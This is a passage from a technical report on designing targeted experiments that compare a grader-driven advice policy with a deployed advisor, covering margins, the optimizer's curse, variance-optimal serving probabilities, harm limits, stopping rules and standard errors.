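An advisor that samples its recommendation may give A to 80% of similar customers and B to the other 20%, so its disagreement with another policy is a matter of degree. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) measures disagreement for each action as the difference between the two policies' probabilities of choosing it. If the other policy gives A to 60% and B to 40%, the probabilities differ by 20 percentage points for each action. When each policy always gives similar customers the same recommendation, this measure reduces to the definition of D used here.

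### The margin rule

A grader may score ag(x) at 0.71 and a0(x) at 0.70. Developers who don't want to change advice over a hundredth of a point can set a margin, m, and treat a case as a disagreement only if

g(x,ag(x)) − g(x,a0(x)) > m

The policy under test is then "give ag(x) if its score is higher by more than m, and otherwise give a0(x)". Microsoft's bot used this type of rule for settings pages, where it could fall back on six options that editors had chosen if the model was not confident enough.

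The running example uses a margin of zero. Suppose a larger margin keeps 4,000 of the 10,000 disagreement cases, and the grader's choice is better by 11 points in those and by 1 point in the other 6,000.

| Policy | Share of cases where it switches | Mean gap in those cases | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the grader | 10% | 5 points | 0.50 points |
| Follow it only above the margin | 4% | 11 points | 0.44 points |

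The cautious policy gets most of the gain from less than half of the switches, and an 11-point gap is much easier to detect than a five-point one. But the two rows describe different policies. An experiment on the 4,000 cases estimates the second value difference, so developers can't use the result to justify following the grader everywhere.

They should fix m before they see any outcomes. Suppose they instead sort the disagreement cases into five equal bands by score gap, look at the results, and follow the grader only in the band where it did best. With 1,000 exploratory serves, each band has about 200 outcomes for the grader's choice and 1,800 for the advisor's. If both choices resolve half of the cases in every band, the estimated gap in each band has a standard error of about 3.7 points. A grader no better than the advisor would then appear, on average, about 4.3 points better in its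 best band. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomized experiments in general, uses the term "winner's curse of the selected treatment" for the difference between the chosen option's estimate and its true mean. Choosing among cumulative margins would produce a smaller bias in the same direction, because the margins share many of the same outcomes.

If developers are unsure which margin they want, they should run the experiment with the smallest one they would consider. They can then evaluate any larger margin by dropping the cases that fall below it, if they specify that margin in advance or confirm the result on fresh data. They can't evaluate a smaller margin, because the service never gave ag(x) in cases below the original one.

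Which cases pass a margin also depends on the scale of the scores. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8 in one case and 0.3 and 0.2 in another, the gap is 0.1 in both. Squaring all the scores keeps their order but changes the gaps to 0.17 and 0.05, so the first case now passes a margin of 0.12. Margins are easiest to interpret when g(x,a) is a predicted resolution rate.

Decision theory suggests how large the margin should be. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a test set. If true gains and errors are both normally distributed, and errors are independent, the best threshold for a single decision is

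threshold = −(mean true gain) × (variance of errors) / (variance of true gains)

Suppose that alternatives are on average two points worse than the advisor's choice, with a standard deviation of five points, and that the grader's errors have a standard deviation of ten points. The threshold is then 2 × 100 / 25 = 8 points. If alternatives were on average as good as the advisor's choice, the threshold would be zero.

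This is only a rough guide for an advice service. Any error in the score of a0(x) affects all four comparisons, so the comparisons' errors are not independent, and a service that has never served the alternatives doesn't know their mean or spread. In Hu and Tang's experiments, rules based on this reasoning did not beat keeping whatever scored better, at least over whole runs. Those runs made many decisions in sequence on the same test items, and the formula does not cover that case.

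### Disagreements that come from noise

A high disagreement rate does not show that the grader picks better advice than the advisor. If there are five equally good candidates and the grader's scores are pure noise, its top choice has a one in five chance of matching the advisor's, so the two disagree in 80% of cases. In the running example, D would contain 80,000 cases and Δ would be zero. With 20 candidates, the disagreement rate would be 95%.

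Noise could also produce the 10% disagreement rate in the running example. If the five candidates were equally good in 12,500 cases and the grader chose among them at random, it would disagree with the advisor in about 10,000 of those cases. If it agreed with the advisor in all the other cases, the overall rate would be 10%.

Increasing the margin removes these cases slowly. When the noise is normally distributed and independent across candidates, a margin of one standard deviation of the noise reduces the 80% to about 51%, and a margin of two reduces it to about 21%. Averaging several scores per candidate makes a given margin more effective, since the average of four independent scores has half the standard deviation. Without a margin, averaging pure noise doesn't help, because one of the five averages is still the highest.

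Developers can easily check a grader for random noise by running it twice on old cases. A grader that chooses at random picks the same candidate both times in only 20% of cases. But a trained reward model may return the same wrong score every time, so a consistent preference can still be wrong.

### The optimizer's curse

The difference in predicted quality, g(x,ag(x)) − g(x,a0(x)), overstates the gain from switching even if the grader's scores are right on average for every candidate, because picking the top scorer favours candidates that the grader overrates. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

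With five equally good candidates and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the truth. The predicted gain is zero in the 20% of cases where the grader picks a0(x), so it averages 1.16/0.8, or about 1.45 standard deviations, in the other 80%. If the errors have a standard deviation of four percentage points, the grader will on average predict a gain of almost six points when it disagrees, even though the true gain is zero, and this false gain is larger than the real gap in the running example.

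The bias is smaller when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulate a choice among three alternatives whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of one. If all three are equally good, the chosen one disappoints by 0.85 on average. If neighbouring alternatives are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54, and at three it is 0.07. (The original paper had given 0.22 for a separation of one, so the problem is more persistent than its readers would have thought.)

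Adding candidates increases the overstatement. Hu and Tang give the expected maximum of four standard normal draws as about 1.03, and of 16 as about 1.77. More candidates also raise the quality of the best advice available. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that when true quality is normally distributed, the best of N samples is expected to exceed the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations for large N. In Hu and Tang's model, the real advantage and the overstatement grow in the same proportion. If true differences and errors have equal variance, half of the top-scored candidate's apparent advantage over the average candidate is real, whether there are four candidates or 16. This constant share depends on the normal distribution. If the grader occasionally makes enormous errors, a longer list makes it more likely that one of those errors determines the top-scored candidate.

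Hu and Tang measured the overstatement by scoring rewrites on 600 questions that had played no part in the selection. They looked at 72 rewrites that a system had accepted in its first round:

| Questions used for selection | Overstatement measured | Overstatement predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

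The model fits the averages well but is off by several points on individual settings. Adding questions reduces this bias because the errors come from chance in a small test set, but scoring more cases doesn't reduce errors that a grader learned in training.

A margin doesn't remove the curse either, since a large gap in scores can come from a large error. In another of Hu and Tang's calculations, a single alternative is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise, and the system accepts it only if it scores better. When accepted, it appears better by about half a standard deviation on average.

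The experiment itself avoids this bias. The grader picks ag(x) before Y exists, so errors in its scores affect which advice the service tests but do not inflate the measured outcomes.

### One grader or many plausible policies

Learning theorists have studied related rules for deciding where data are worth collecting. In disagreement-based active learning, a program learns to classify examples while trying to request few correct labels. According to *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014), the program requests a label only if it can't infer the best classifier's answer from the information it already has. In the simplest version, it keeps every classifier that is consistent with the labels so far. It requests a new example's label only if those classifiers disagree, because otherwise the label could not help to choose between them.

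How much this saves depends on the disagreement coefficient. To calculate it, we take all classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a share r of examples, find the share of examples on which at least one of them differs from the best one, and divide that share by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all r. It is 2 for classifiers that split a uniform scale from 0 to 1 at a threshold, because a threshold can differ from the best one by up to r in either direction.

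*Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) shows that when the disagreement coefficient is bounded and some classifier makes no errors, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. If even the best classifier makes errors, *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) shows that the worst-case number of labels includes an unavoidable term equal to that classifier's error rate times the number of examples. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2017) considers several possible answers with different costs, and finds exponential savings in labels under low noise but possibly none in the worst case.

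These results assume that a label shows which classifiers are right, but an outcome is evidence only about the advice served.

Active epsilon-greedy exploration adapts the idea to this situation. Ordinary epsilon-greedy usually takes the action that looks best so far, and with a small probability ε picks at random among all actions. The active version, which Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, describe, works as follows for each new case:

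1. Find the policy that did best on past data, and the action it would take here.
2. For every other action, find the best policy that would take that action here instead.
3. If that policy did almost as well on past data, keep the action as plausible and give it probability ε/K, where K is the number of actions. Otherwise give it probability zero.

The definition of "almost as well" becomes stricter as data accumulate. Bietti and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best policy's action always stays among those explored, and that the learned policy is about as good as one learned by exploring every action. They also bound regret, the total loss compared with always following the best policy. Over T cases, regret grows at most like T^(2/3), the same worst case as for ordinary epsilon-greedy, and under favourable conditions it grows like T^(1/3). For 100,000 cases, these bounds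 are about 2,150 and 46, ignoring constants and logarithms.

They also tested the method on classification datasets, revealing only the outcome of the chosen action. On 324 held-out datasets with one way of coding losses, it did significantly better than ordinary epsilon-greedy on 37 and worse on two. Compared with a greedy method that never explored on purpose, it did better on only 10 and worse on 33. Greedy learning can do well because variety in the cases leads it to try different actions anyway. These comparisons measure losses during learning, not how useful the logs are for evaluating another policy later.

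Targeting a single grader has the narrower purpose of finding out whether its policy is better than the advisor's, and all 1,000 exploratory serves go toward that comparison. With only one grader, the disagreement coefficient is 1, since the region where it differs from the advisor has size exactly d. Five graders that each disagree with the advisor in 10% of cases could together disagree with it in anywhere from 10% to 50%. If they proposed two different alternatives in each of these cases, each alternative would get about 500 of the 1,000 serves.

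The better of two policies may still be far from the best one. Active epsilon-greedy guarantees a policy close to the best of those it considers, because it uses past outcomes to determine which actions remain plausible. A single-grader experiment uses the grader's score instead, so if the grader gives the best recommendation a low score, the service never tries it. Developers with several credible graders may reasonably accept a less precise comparison to test more of the graders' proposals.

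### Freezing the definition

The grader's version and prompt, the source of candidates, the test for equivalent texts, and the margin determine ag(x) and D. Developers should freeze all of them, along with the advisor, until the experiment ends. If the grader or advisor runs on an outside company's model, developers should fix the model version where the company allows it.

They should also log what each system chose at the time. If the grader's scores are random, recomputing ag(x) later can give a different answer and lead an analyst to put cases in the wrong group. A usable row contains the case as the systems received it, all candidates with their scores, both choices, the advice served and its propensity, the outcome, and the version of each component.

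Karampatziakis and colleagues logged a wider set of candidates than the rules allowed the bot to use, and kept numbered versions of the rules. This let them estimate the effect of a new rule from old data if the rule only removed options. If it allowed more options, they could find the affected cases but could not estimate the effect in the same way, because the bot had never taken those actions. They also recommend keeping a separate log for the analysis, so that developers working on something else don't unknowingly change a field it needs.

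Components that nobody thinks of as part of the experiment can break it too. The Microsoft bot generated its random numbers from a user identifier and the text of the question, so that a user who repeated a question got the same response. At one point the identifier started arriving empty for a large fraction of users, and the team's offline estimates stopped matching the live results.

If the advisor changes midway, the pooled result may not describe any decision the developers face. Suppose that the grader and the advisor disagree in 10% of the first 50,000 cases, and that the grader's choice is better by five points on average in those cases. The developers then deploy a new advisor that has learned to make most of the grader's better choices. In the next 50,000 cases, the two disagree only 6% of the time, and the grader's choice is worse by one point on average. Averaged over all cases,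 following the grader would have gained 0.5 points per case before the update and lost 0.06 after it. The pooled estimate is a gain of 0.22 points, although switching to the grader now would make the service slightly worse.

Updating the grader creates the same problem. The simplest response is to end the experiment at the update and start another. Developers can reuse some of the old data by running the new versions on the stored cases. Jeunen notes that most updates to production models are incremental, so old and new versions often make the same choices. A stored case remains useful if both recommendations in the new comparison had a known propensity above zero. If the new grader prefers a third recommendation, the service has to collect new outcomes.

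## Setting the probability of serving each alternative

After freezing D, the developers must choose e(x), the probability of serving the grader's preferred advice in each disagreement case. The running example has used 0.1 so far. A higher probability gives more outcomes for ag(x) but fewer for a0(x), and it exposes more customers to advice that may be worse.

### The split with the least variance

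*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026) derives the serving probabilities that give the most precise estimate of Δ for a given number of cases. The result also covers policies that choose at random. Let δ(x,a) be the probability that the grader-following policy gives advice a in case x, minus the probability that the deployed advisor gives it. Let p(x,a) be the probability that the experiment serves a in case x.

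To reduce noise, the analyst subtracts a control variate, m(x,a), from each outcome. This is a constant or a prediction of the outcome. Each row then contributes

δ(x,a) × (Y − m(x,a)) / p(x,a)

plus the difference between the two policies that the predictions imply. The average of these contributions is an unbiased estimate of Δ however poor the predictions are, provided the developers fix them before the experiment.

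The variance depends on the residual second moment, s(x,a), which is the average of (Y − m(x,a))². When the experiment serves a, the square of the expression above averages δ(x,a)² s(x,a) / p(x,a)². This happens with probability p(x,a), so one factor of p cancels, and the part of the variance that developers can control is

Σ δ(x,a)² s(x,a) / p(x,a)

where the sum runs over all the advice available in case x. Raising p(x,a) slightly shrinks its term at the rate δ(x,a)² s(x,a) / p(x,a)². Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best allocation makes this rate the same for all advice with a nonzero δ. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one piece of advice to another would lower the total. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for p gives

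p(x,a) proportional to |δ(x,a)| × √s(x,a)

The sum is convex in the probabilities, so this is the overall minimum.

In a disagreement case between two deterministic policies, δ is 1 for ag(x), −1 for a0(x) and 0 for the other three recommendations. The rule never serves those three, and

e(x) = √s(x,ag(x)) / (√s(x,ag(x)) + √s(x,a0(x)))

If m predicts the mean outcomes perfectly, s is the ordinary variance, which is μ(1 − μ) for a yes-or-no outcome. In the running example, s is 0.2475 for the grader's choice and 0.25 for the advisor's, so the best e(x) is 49.9%. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, which samples each group in proportion to its standard deviation. The split moves far from even only when one outcome is much more predictable than the other. If the grader's advice resolved 99% of these cases, the best e(x) would be 17%.

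Developers can't calculate these variances in advance, because the log has no outcomes for ag(x) in D. Gupta and Maji fit their model of outcomes to a historical log that served all actions equally often, which a deterministic advisor never produces. For a yes-or-no outcome, developers can avoid estimating anything by setting m to 1/2 in every case. Y − m is then always plus or minus 1/2, so s is 0.25 for all advice, and an even split is exactly optimal with this control variate.

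In *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) replace the unknown means and variances with upper bounds and reach the same split, with p(x,a) proportional to |δ(x,a)|. They prove that no other allocation has a smaller worst-case variance. In their example, one policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%, and the other with 10%, 40% and 50%. The best experiment tries the first two actions equally often and never tries the third, even though both policies choose it half the time.

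Developers who do have predictions of outcomes should not trust them too far when setting probabilities. Douglas and colleagues show that very noisy predictions can produce an allocation worse than a uniform one. They recommend pulling each prediction toward the average for its case by a share

w = 1 − (covariance of predictions and outcomes) / (variance of predictions)

computed on data that the model has not seen. If the covariance is 0.01 and the variance is 0.04, w is 0.75, and a predicted resolution rate of 90% in a case that averages 60% becomes 67.5%. A mistake here makes the experiment less precise, but it doesn't bias the result as long as every probability that matters stays above zero.

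An A/B test that sends half of the traffic to each system already serves ag(x) and a0(x) equally often in D, so for two deterministic policies, following the theorem barely changes which data the service collects. Gupta and Maji's design saves a lot of traffic in their simulations, but those simulations use policies that choose at random among 25 to 75 actions.

### Where the policies agree

In the agreement region, δ is zero for all five recommendations, so the sum is zero whatever the probabilities are. Any logging policy is therefore optimal there under the theorem. Gupta and Maji choose uniformly among all actions in this case.

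In the running example, this would give 72,000 of the 90,000 customers in the agreement region advice that neither system recommends, without making the estimate of Δ any more precise. The convention matters little in the paper's simulations, where two randomized policies would rarely have identical probabilities. A service with a deterministic advisor should keep serving a0(x) where the two systems agree.

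Gupta and Maji also mix 5% of uniform exploration into every case. This keeps actions whose outcomes are noisier than the model predicted from getting very small probabilities. Here, it would add 3,600 exploratory serves in the agreement region, more than three times the whole budget of 1,000. In D, it would add another 300 serves of recommendations that neither system prefers. Setting a minimum for e(x) within D gives the same protection for estimating Δ. A minimum rate of exploration in the agreement region can help find errors that both systems share, but developers should decide on it separately.

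### A limit on exploratory serves

Splitting the 10,000 disagreement cases in D evenly would take 5,000 exploratory serves. If the service allows only 1,000, it can either split the first 2,000 cases evenly or serve ag(x) in one-tenth of all 10,000.

| Design | Outcomes for ag(x) | Outcomes for a0(x) | Standard error of the gap within D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, 10,000 cases | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 points |
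| Even split, 2,000 cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| One in ten, 10,000 cases | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1.7 points |

The uneven design is better when serves are limited. The theorem assumes that every case places the same burden on the service, but a case that gets the deployed advice adds no extra burden.

Exploratory serves may also differ in the burden they impose. Let c(x) be the burden of serving ag(x) in case x, such as staff time or the expected harm if the advice fails, and write s(x) for s(x,ag(x)). The developers want to minimize the sum of s(x)/e(x) over D while keeping the sum of c(x)e(x) within a limit. The first sum leaves out the noise in the outcomes for a0(x), which hardly matters when e(x) is small. At e(x) = 0.1, raising e(x) increases that noise only about 1% as fast as it reduces the noise from ag(x).

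Spending slightly more on case x reduces the variance by s(x) / (e(x)² c(x)) per unit of cost. At the best allocation, this is the same in every case, so

e(x) proportional to √(s(x)/c(x))

An alternative that costs four times as much should get half the probability. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) derives the equivalent rule for groups of cases, where the number of observations is proportional to the group's share of the target population times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the cost. To turn the proportion into a probability, let b be the budget per disagreement case:

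e(x) = b × √(s(x)/c(x)) / (average of √(s(x)c(x)) over D)

When all costs are equal, this rule has the same form as the one in *Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025) for choosing which records to annotate when the budget covers only some of them.

Suppose the grader selects a call from a specialist in 2,000 of the 10,000 disagreement cases, a call costs four times as much as other advice, and the budget covers 1,000 serves of other advice. The rule sets e(x) to 4.2% where the grader selects a call and 8.3% elsewhere. Using 6.25% everywhere would cost the same, but the variance of the estimated average outcome for ag(x) would be about 11% higher. The gain from the rule is modest unless costs differ greatly.

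Varying e(x) with s(x) usually gains even less. *Adaptive Sampling of Costly Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) shows that the saving from a similar rule depends only on how much the residual standard deviation varies among participants, and is zero if it is constant. If the grader's advice resolved 20% of cases in one half of D and 50% in the other, the best allocation would reduce the variance of the average outcome for ag(x) by only about 1%. A design that learns the allocation as it goes would lose some of that gain while learning. Most services can use a constant e(x) and lower it only where serving the alternative is unusually costly.

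The formula can also give a probability above the service's maximum, or even above 1. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) caps probabilities above 1 and recalculates the others. Developers can do the same using the service's maximum as the cap.

### Using the advisor's old log for comparison

The advisor's log already contains thousands of outcomes for a0(x) in D, so collecting more may seem wasteful. Tucker and Joachims study which extra data would best reduce the variance of a policy's estimated value, given an existing log, and call this augmentation logging. They pool the old and new rows and divide each outcome by the average propensity of the advice over both periods.

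If the policy under evaluation is deterministic, all the extra data should come from that policy. Advice it would never give has no weight in the estimate of the policy's value, so serving it wastes a case. Here, e(x) should therefore be 1 until the service has enough outcomes.

That result concerns the value of one policy, but the same calculation works for the difference between two. If both pieces of advice have equally noisy outcomes, the variance is lowest when half of the pooled disagreement cases got ag(x) and half got a0(x). If new cases make up a share α of the pool, the best e(x) is 1/(2α) when α is more than one half, and 1 otherwise. Without an old log, α is 1, so the best e(x) is again 1/2.

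In the running example, the service could serve ag(x) in the next 1,000 disagreement cases and compare the results with 10,000 old ones. The standard error of the gap would be about 1.7 points, the same as with an e(x) of 0.1, but the experiment would need 10,000 incoming cases instead of 100,000.

However, the calculation assumes that old and new cases come from the same distribution and that advice works as well now as it did then. If a faulty product update made every recommendation three percentage points less effective during the experiment, the grader's choice would resolve 52% of disagreement cases. Compared with the advisor's old 50%, this would look like a two-point gain instead of five, and a larger sample would not correct the error. If the service randomizes between the two pieces of advice during the same period, the update affects both equally and the estimated gap is still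 five points.

The agreement region offers a partial check, because customers there get the same advice before and during the experiment. A three-point fall would be easy to see among 9,000 new agreement cases. But the check would miss a change that affected only cases like those in D.

Developers should therefore keep a concurrent comparison unless time is severely limited. Even then, splitting the next 2,000 disagreement cases equally would take only 20,000 incoming cases. Developers would have to accept a standard error of 2.2 points to avoid relying on old data.

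### Several graders, or graders not yet built

Developers may want one experiment to serve for several graders. Douglas and colleagues give each candidate policy a probability of being the one that matters, and look for the logging policy with the smallest average squared error. The solution treats the candidates as if they were a single policy whose probability for each action is

√(average of π(a|x)²)

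where π(a|x) is a candidate's probability of choosing a in case x, and the average is over candidates. They call this a second-moment pseudo-target. A deterministic grader has a π of 0 or 1, so the average is just the share of graders that prefer a.

Suppose that, in a group of cases, four graders prefer recommendation B and one prefers C, and that the outcomes are equally noisy. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2:1, so the service should show B twice as often as C. Out of 1,000 exploratory serves, B would get 667 and C 333, whereas a split in proportion to the graders' preferences would give them 800 and 200. Compared with the proportional split, the square-root split reduces the standard error of C's resolution rate from 3.5 to 2.7 percentage points and raises B's only from 1.8 to 1.9.

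Tucker and Joachims aim to limit the largest variance for any candidate, so they use the highest probability that any candidate gives to an action. This rule would divide the serves equally between B and C, even if 99 graders preferred B. The pseudo-target makes more sense when developers have a good idea which grader they will deploy, since they can give that grader more weight.

Collecting data for a grader that doesn't exist yet is harder. Both papers prove that, if developers know nothing about the future policy or the outcomes, they should serve all actions equally often. This is a minimax result, meaning that equal serving minimizes the worst possible error. In the running example, it would mean 80,000 exploratory serves.

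Douglas and colleagues point out that serving each alternative with equal probability can produce very imprecise estimates and a poor service, and that it stops being optimal once developers know something about rewards. Since most updates are incremental, a service could train several versions of its current grader on different parts of its data and use their choices as the candidates.

Spreading the serves over many alternatives soon leaves too few for each. Another of the paper's results is that including an alternative reduces the squared error of a policy's estimated value if the expected number of times it is served in similar cases exceeds about 1/μ(x,a). At a resolution rate of 50%, this threshold is about two serves. Serving an alternative that few times may be better than leaving it out, but two outcomes are almost no evidence of whether the advice is good.

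### Guaranteeing a minimum level of service

Wan and colleagues require an experiment to achieve, in expectation, at least a share 1 − ε of the advisor's value, whatever the true outcomes are. In every case, the experiment must therefore serve each piece of advice with at least 1 − ε times the advisor's own probability of giving it. If it served some advice less often than this, the requirement would fail if that advice always worked and everything else never did. For a deterministic advisor, e(x), the probability of serving the alternative, can therefore be at most ε.

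The running example satisfies this with ε = 0.1. When ε is below one-half, the best design under the limit is a simple mixture that serves ag(x) with probability ε and a0(x) otherwise. For policies that choose at random, a simple mixture of the two can be much less efficient than the design that Wan and colleagues compute.

*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) uses the same kind of requirement but aims to learn about every action. Zhu and Kveton show that mixing the production policy with uniform exploration, a common industry practice, is generally not the best way to do so. In their example, the production policy chooses three actions with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the experiment has to keep 80% of that policy's value. Mixing in as much uniform exploration as this requirement allows raises the rarest action's probability to 20.5%.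 Their "water-filling" method first multiplies each probability by 0.8, leaving 8%, 24% and 48%. It then uses the remaining 20% to raise the lowest probabilities to the same level, giving 26%, 26% and 48%.

With a deterministic advisor and five recommendations, water-filling gives the same result as uniform mixing. If the service must keep 90% of the advisor's value, each of the four alternatives gets 2.5% of serves. The grader's preferred advice is therefore served a quarter as often as it would be in a targeted experiment with the same limit.

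Past data can relax the limit. If the log shows that some cases go well, the experiment can take larger risks in others and still keep the required share of the total. But a limit on the total can allow too much risk in D. In the running example, the service resolves 68% of all cases, so it would have to keep resolving at least 61.2%. It could serve ag(x) in every disagreement case and still pass, because the agreement region alone would bring the total to 63%. If that advice never worked, customers in D would go from a 50% chance of a solution to none. The service should set the limit within D, and preferably for each important group of customers.

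### Caps and stopping rules

A limit on the average outcome doesn't limit the number of people affected, so the service may also want a hard cap on exploratory serves. If e(x) is 0.1 in each of 10,000 cases, the number of exploratory serves has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30. A cap of 1,000 would therefore end the randomization early about half the time, and the last cases would have no chance of getting ag(x). Lowering e(x) to 0.094 makes this unlikely. Separate caps may be necessary for repeat customers, or for advice that uses a scarce resource such as specialists' time.

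Developers should write a stopping rule for harm before the experiment starts. For example, they could stop if the grader's advice has resolved 80 or fewer of its first 200 cases. If the true resolution rate of the grader's advice is 35%, this rule stops the experiment about 94% of the time. If the true rate is 50%, the same as the advisor's, the rule stops the experiment by mistake about 0.3% of the time. The rule usually misses moderate harm. At a true rate of 45%, it stops the experiment less than 10% of the time.

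If outcomes take two weeks to arrive, many customers may get bad advice before anyone can apply the rule. A short initial phase with an e(x) of 0.01 reduces this risk. Exploratory outcomes from that phase would each have a weight of 100, so it is usually better to use them only as a safety check.

Stopping early because the grader looks better needs more care. If developers test for a difference at ten evenly spaced points, each at the usual 5% level, and stop at the first significant result, they will find a difference about 19% of the time when there is none. They can wait for the planned end or use an anytime-valid method, which keeps its error rate however often they look. These methods can change the best allocation a little. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* covers the case where a group has n observations and uncertainty shrinks in proportion to n to the power −β. The best n is then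 proportional to the cost per observation to the power −1/(1 + β). With β = 1, as for a variance, quadrupling that cost halves the best sample size. With β = 1/2, as for the width of an ordinary confidence interval, quadrupling it reduces the best sample size to about 40% of what it was.

The probabilities should stay fixed between these checks. Zhu and Kveton note that systems that shift traffic toward alternatives that seem to be working collect little data on the others, and that simple averages from such data can be biased.

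### Leaving out high-stakes cases

Some disagreements are too dangerous to randomize, such as those where one piece of advice could cause an injury or an irreversible loss. The cost rule never sets e(x) to zero for these cases. If a serve costs 100 times as much as usual, the rule reduces an e(x) of 0.1 to 0.01, and 500 such cases would produce about five exploratory serves. Each would have a weight of 100, so a single success would move the estimate of Δ by 0.1 points, a fifth of the true effect. These serves would expose people to serious harm for very little information, so an e(x) of zero is more sensible.

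Exclusion leaves part of Δ unknown. Suppose the service excludes 5% of D, or 500 cases, and that the advisor resolves half of these, as it does elsewhere in D. The grader's choice might resolve none of them or all of them, so the gap there could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. These cases are 0.5% of the total:

0.10 × 0.05 × (±0.5) = ±0.0025

This is half the true effect of 0.005. If the gap in the other 9,500 cases is five points, they contribute 0.00475, so Δ lies between 0.00225 and 0.00725. The grader-following policy is still better than the advisor overall. But if the service excluded more than about 9% of D, the range would include zero, and no amount of data from the remaining cases could show which policy is better.

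The simplest solution is to evaluate a policy that developers would be willing to deploy. This policy keeps the advisor's choice in excluded cases and follows the grader in all others. Its value difference is 0.00475, with no unknown part.

The service has to decide which cases to exclude before it draws the advice at random, using only what it knows at that point. If staff could remove a case after seeing which advice was drawn, they would tend to remove cases where the grader's choice looked bad, which would make the grader look better than it is.

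## How much more the targeted data tell

With e(x) at 0.1, the support service collects about 1,000 outcomes for the grader's choice in disagreement cases and 9,000 for the advisor's. The true difference in value, Δ, is half a percentage point, so the experiment is useful only if the estimate's random error is much smaller than that.

### The variance of the estimate

The estimate of Δ is an average over all n cases. A case outside D contributes zero. A case in D contributes (Y − m)/e if the customer got ag(x), and −(Y − m)/(1 − e) if the customer got a0(x). Here m is a constant control variate, and e is the same in every disagreement case.

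The variance of one contribution is its average square minus the square of its average. Write σ² for the average of (Y − m)². Since only a share d of the cases lies in D:

Average square = d × (e × σ²/e² + (1 − e) × σ²/(1 − e)²) = dσ²(1/e + 1/(1 − e))

The square of the average is Δ², which is 0.000025 here and small enough to ignore. Averaging over n independent cases divides the variance by n:

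Variance of the estimated Δ ≈ (dσ²/n)(1/e + 1/(1 − e))

When m is 1/2, σ² is 0.25. The variance in the running example is then (0.10 × 0.25 / 100,000) × (10 + 1.11), or 0.0000028. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0017, or 0.17 percentage points. The true effect is three times the standard error, so an experiment of this size would find a significant difference at the usual 5% level about 85% of the time.

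Nine-tenths of this variance comes from the 1/e term, because outcomes for ag(x) are the scarce ones. If B is the number of exploratory serves, which equals n × d × e, then for small e

Standard error ≈ dσ/√B

The formula no longer contains the number of cases. Halving d halves the standard error, but it also halves Δ if the gap within D stays the same, so the number of serves needed to detect a given gap within D does not depend on how often the two systems disagree. With e at 0.1, it takes about 870 serves to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and about 5,400 for a two-point gap. A low disagreement rate does make the experiment slower, because the service needs more incoming cases to make the same number of serves. If d were 1%, it would need a million cases to make 1,000 serves at the same e.

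The formula leaves out several things that can make the real uncertainty larger:

- **No control variate.** If the analyst weights the raw outcomes, σ² becomes the average of Y², and the standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.25 points.
- **Repeat customers.** The formula treats cases as independent. Suppose the service randomizes customers instead of cases, each customer brings five disagreement cases, and outcomes for the same customer have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1.8 times as large, and the standard error is 0.22 points.
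- **Missing outcomes.** If only 60% of customers answer a follow-up question, the standard error is also about 0.22 points. The estimate may be biased as well, if the advice affects who answers.
- **Varying gaps.** If m is a prediction for each case instead of a constant, σ² falls, but the variance gains a term for how much the true gap differs from case to case. This is usually tiny. If the grader's choice is better by 15 points in 6,000 cases and worse by 10 in the other 4,000, it adds less than 1%.

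An estimate with a small standard error can also be wrong for reasons that more data won't fix, such as customers competing for the same specialists or Y being a poor measure of whether the advice helped.

### Compared with undirected exploration

If the service instead spreads its 1,000 exploratory serves evenly over all cases and alternatives, only about 25 show ag(x) in a disagreement case. The rest get zero weight in the estimate of Δ, because neither policy would have given that advice.

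The propensity of ag(x) is now 0.01/4, or 0.0025, so 1/e is 400. The standard error is 1.0 percentage points, twice the true effect. Changing one of the 25 outcomes from failure to success would move the estimate by 0.4 points. The difference would be significant in only about 8% of experiments, and the estimate would have the wrong sign in about 31%, compared with about one in 750 with targeting.

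In general, if there are K possible recommendations, undirected exploration gives B × d/(K − 1) informative serves and targeting gives B, so the ratio is

(K − 1)/d

This is 4/0.10 = 40 in the running example, and it would be 190 with 20 possible recommendations. With only two recommendations it falls to 10, and if the grader also disagrees in half of all cases, it falls to 2. Undirected exploration is then nearly as informative for this comparison.

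The ratio also assumes that undirected exploration doesn't favor more promising alternatives. If the service already picks exploratory advice partly by score, and ag(x) therefore gets half of the exploratory serves in D instead of a quarter, the ratio drops from 40 to 20.

Targeting reduces the variance by a slightly smaller factor than it increases the number of informative serves, because it leaves fewer outcomes for a0(x). With 1,000 serves, the variance falls by a factor of about 36 instead of 40. With 5,000 serves, an even split within D, the factor is about 20. To match the precision of the 1,000-serve targeted experiment, undirected exploration at the same rate would need about 3.6 million cases and 36,000 exploratory serves.

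### What an ordinary A/B test wastes

The targeted experiment does not offer the same saving over an ordinary A/B test, which already varies the advice only in D. If the A/B test assigns 10% of customers to the grader-following policy, it serves ag(x) in about 1,000 disagreement cases, as the targeted experiment does.
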